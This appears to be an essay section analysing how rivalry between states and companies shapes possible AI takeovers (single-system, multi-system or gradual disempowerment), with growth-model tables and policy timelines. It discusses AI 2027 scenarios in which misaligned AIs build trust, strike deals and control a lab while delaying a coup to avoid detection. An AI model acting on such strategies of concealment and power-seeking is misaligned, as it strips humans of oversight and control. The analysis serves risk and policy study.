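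Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, governments and companies lose less by ignoring people. Losing control in one area also leads to losing it in another, because whoever controls the economy can influence laws and culture.

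Competition between states makes it harder to stop this process. A government could insist that people make all the important decisions, but it might then have a slower army and a smaller economy than a rival that did not. After the Shenzhen meeting, American officials reported an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. If both sides kept to it, this would slightly reduce the pressure, but it would not affect decisions in companies or civilian government.

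The accounts differ in the number of systems and the time they require:

| | Comparable AI systems | Likely duration | What people must first hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | One | Days to months | Little, if the AI can act through computers |
| Takeover by several systems | Two or more | Months to years | Weapons, factories or essential services |
| Gradual loss of control | Usually many | Years to decades | Most economic and political decisions |

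A single scenario can include more than one kind of takeover. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, takeoff is over by December 2027, which is probably also the last month in which people could have kept control. The AIs then spend more than two years gaining trust, building factories and making a deal before anyone dies. To people living through 2028, this would look more like a gradual handover than a sudden takeover.

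### How long a lead lasts

A slow takeoff does not rule out a takeover by one system. In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a given length becomes more valuable as technology advances faster. If a country needs technology 20 years ahead of its rivals' to defeat them all, it needs a 20-year lead at the ordinary pace of progress. If AI compresses 20 years of progress into two, a two-year lead is enough, even though many people would call a two-year takeoff slow. At the 50-fold speedup in *AI 2027*, two months of research produce about eight years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms.

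Kokotajlo's argument assumes the lead stays the same length in calendar time. The lead might shrink, because the follower could also use AI to copy the leader faster. The argument is therefore strongest when the leader keeps its discoveries secret and can prevent theft.

A lead also grows faster if the leader has more chips. This table uses the earlier growth formula with λ = 1, no copying between the two sides, and a fixed stock of chips for each. It shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's when the leader completes its 32-fold gain.

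| Leader's head start | r = 0.7, equal chips | r = 0.7, 4.5 times the chips | r = 2, equal chips | r = 2, 4.5 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 9 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 2 months | 1.06 | 10 | 2.4 | 27 |
| 7 months | 1.25 | 16 | 9 | 32 |

With equal chips, a two-month lead gives the leading project little advantage if r is 0.7 and a fairly modest one if r is 2. A merger of American companies might give the leading project 4.5 times the chips, which would put it far ahead at either value of r. The advantage is smaller if extra research input helps less. At λ = 0.5, a two-month head start with 4.5 times the chips makes the leader's software about 5 times as good at r = 0.7 and 12 times as good at r = 2.

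But better software does not translate directly into power over other countries. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) studies when an early lead turns into lasting economic dominance. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of investing quickly counteract these effects.

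A much simpler formula than Sytsma's shows how the balance can tip:

growth rate of the gap = f − d

where f is the strength of the feedback that widens the gap and d is the rate at which the follower closes it by copying. If f is 0.3 a year and d is 0.5, the gap falls to 37 per cent of its original size after five years. If decoupling and better security reduce d to 0.1, the gap grows to 2.7 times its original size. The same initial lead can therefore fade or become permanent, depending partly on how much the two countries share.

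Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both outcomes. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce lasting dominance but was not necessary, because a leader could also pull away by using its AI more widely and reinvesting the profits. This supports Kokotajlo's conclusion without requiring a fast takeoff.

The follower's best chance to prevent dominance was to act while the gap was small. Acting later usually failed if the leader's advantage came from an intelligence explosion, but could often delay or prevent dominance if the advantage came from investment and wider use. Rivals therefore have more opportunity in a long takeoff to keep several comparable systems in existence.

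The model leaves out loss of control over AI and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It is therefore more useful for judging which country's AI would dominate than whether that country would control it. A country that took the economic lead with misaligned AI might have given one system the advantage that Bostrom feared.

### The argument from rivalry to takeover

The case that rivalry selects the kind of takeover has three steps:

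1. Rivalry changes how fast AI develops, how concentrated chips and researchers are, and how much each side keeps secret.
2. These things determine how many comparable systems exist and how much time people have to react.
3. The number of systems and the time available determine which kind of takeover is possible.

Different forms of rivalry should then favour different takeovers:

| Political situation | Comparable systems | Time to react | Most likely kind of takeover |
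|---|---|---|---|
| One country pools its chips and cuts off its rival | One | Short, unless the leader pauses | By one system |
| Two secret national projects are nearly level | Two | Short, because neither dares to pause | By a deal between the two |
| Many companies compete and copy each other | Many | Depends mainly on the technology | By several systems, or gradual |
| Blockades and sabotage slow both sides | Two or more | Longer | Gradual, perhaps beginning with the armed forces |
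| Rivals agree to go slowly and check each other | Several | Years | Gradual |

The last row resembles what the AI Futures Project now recommends. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade of solving alignment and spreading power widely. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Larsen says development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would advance together, so none could easily gain a decisive advantage. But ten years would be long enough for people to become dependent on AI, so the plan would need to prevent a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover.

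The evidence for the first step is fairly good. The Manhattan Project showed that a government can concentrate resources quickly in wartime, and export controls have helped keep China's share of compute small. The evidence on speed is weaker because nobody has observed a takeoff.

The second step needs a qualification, because people may not use the time they have. In the scenario, OpenBrain's managers have evidence against Agent-4 well before superintelligence arrives, but they hesitate because of China. Secrecy also reduces what people can do with the time. New security rules push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might leak information, and only about ten people inside the secret project have experience of aligning very advanced AI. Bringing in several dozen outside experts multiplies that expertise by about five, while the slowdown only doubles the length of the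 last stage of takeoff. A government that wanted to make a short takeoff safer could therefore start by letting more people examine the models.

The third step is the weakest. In *AI 2027*, the same race with the same two-month lead ends in extinction in one branch and human survival in the other, which contradicts the idea that rivalry decides the outcome. Only two committee members would have to change their votes to change which branch occurs. The race ending involves two rival projects, but it would probably also end badly with one, because Agent-5 already controls OpenBrain and could plausibly carry out a coup by itself. It waits because acting openly would be risky.

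Rivalry can make some kinds of AI takeover much more likely and others much less likely, but it does not alone decide which kind becomes possible. Other factors could prevent any takeover, or cause one even when the political situation is favourable.

### Technical facts may matter more

Rivalry affects how much effort goes into alignment, but not how hard alignment is. If every frontier AI had the goals its developers intended, none of these takeovers by misaligned AI would occur, however intense the race. People could still misuse AI to seize power, as some of OpenBrain's managers consider doing. If alignment were very difficult, every country's systems might be misaligned, and having more systems would offer little protection.

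The length of takeoff also depends on technical facts. In the growth model, lowering r from 2 to 0.7 lengthens takeoff from 17 months to 59 at λ = 1, and from 22 months to 41 at λ = 0.5. Giving the leading project 4.5 times the chips makes takeoff 4.5 times as fast at λ = 1 and about twice as fast at λ = 0.5. The technical and political effects are therefore roughly the same size in this model.

That comparison depends on which takeoff speeds one considers plausible. If a new discovery let existing chips support superintelligence within days, no government could change the result after takeoff began. If every advance needed months of experiments, governments would have many chances to intervene. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says people understand much less about how far this automation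 will accelerate AI capabilities.

The objection is therefore strong against predicting a particular kind of takeover from politics alone. It is a weaker reason to ignore politics, because although governments cannot choose r, they can choose whether to merge projects or share discoveries. Concentration of chips can also matter even if the technology does not favour a runaway takeoff. At r = 0.7, a leader with a two-month head start has almost no software advantage if it has as many chips as its rival, but about a tenfold advantage if it has 4.5 times as many.

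### Companies could race without states

Commercial competition might produce a similar race even if China had no AI industry. The attempts to slow down in 2026 suggest that American companies feared each other at least as much as they feared China. In the variant scenario with three close American competitors, managers release models early even without government pressure, because they need the revenue to pay for more chips and power.

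*AI 2027* makes China look more important than it was in 2026, when the leading company's closest competitors were American. In the scenario, the theft brings the Chinese company DeepCent closer to OpenBrain than any American competitor. By July 2027, the other American companies are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, so without China, OpenBrain could pause for several months and still be ahead.

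The objection is right about the speed of the race but less convincing about the kind of takeover, because companies cannot seize their competitors' chips, give AI control of an army or blockade Taiwan. Commercial competition alone would therefore probably produce several comparable systems quickly, with strong pressure to use them throughout the economy. These conditions fit Critch's automated companies and a gradual loss of control better than a takeover by one system. Rivalry between states matters more if it leads a government to concentrate the industry or give AI control of weapons.

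### Chip factories may come too late

Some ways governments compete take years to have an effect. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and took more than four years to begin large-scale production there. If takeoff were over within two years, a new chip factory would come too late to affect it, as would most power plants not yet under construction. Subsidizing chip factories would then not affect which kind of takeover was possible.

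Other measures act much faster:

| Measure | Time until it affects AI development |
|---|---|
| Sabotage, or an order to stop training | Days to weeks |
| Pooling the chips that a country already has | Months |
| Banning exports of new AI chips | About a year |
| Building a chip factory | Three to five years |
| Developing new chip-making machines | Often longer still |

A ban on chip exports works this quickly because so much of the world's AI compute is new. Governments could still use the first three measures in a two-year takeoff. Pooling chips is also the measure most likely to leave a single leading system, so the possibility of a very short takeoff does not make politics irrelevant.

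Decisions made before a takeoff would also help determine whether China had a comparable system. If a takeoff began in 2027, the United States would have about seven times China's compute, partly because it has restricted exports to China since 2022. A new factory could not change this ratio in time.

Takeoff may also come later than the objection assumes. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035, if development goes as fast as technically feasible. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that it will arrive after January 2030, when factories begun now could be making chips. Any deliberate slowdown would raise that chance.

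Measures that take years, such as building chip factories, matter most if takeoff comes late or lasts a long time. A chip factory that opens in 2030 cannot affect a takeoff that ends in 2028. A late or long takeoff could also allow several systems to develop side by side and people to hand over control gradually. An agreement to slow down could itself make slow measures important. If it delays superintelligence until 2040, the country with the most chip factories will be in the best position to break the agreement and race ahead.
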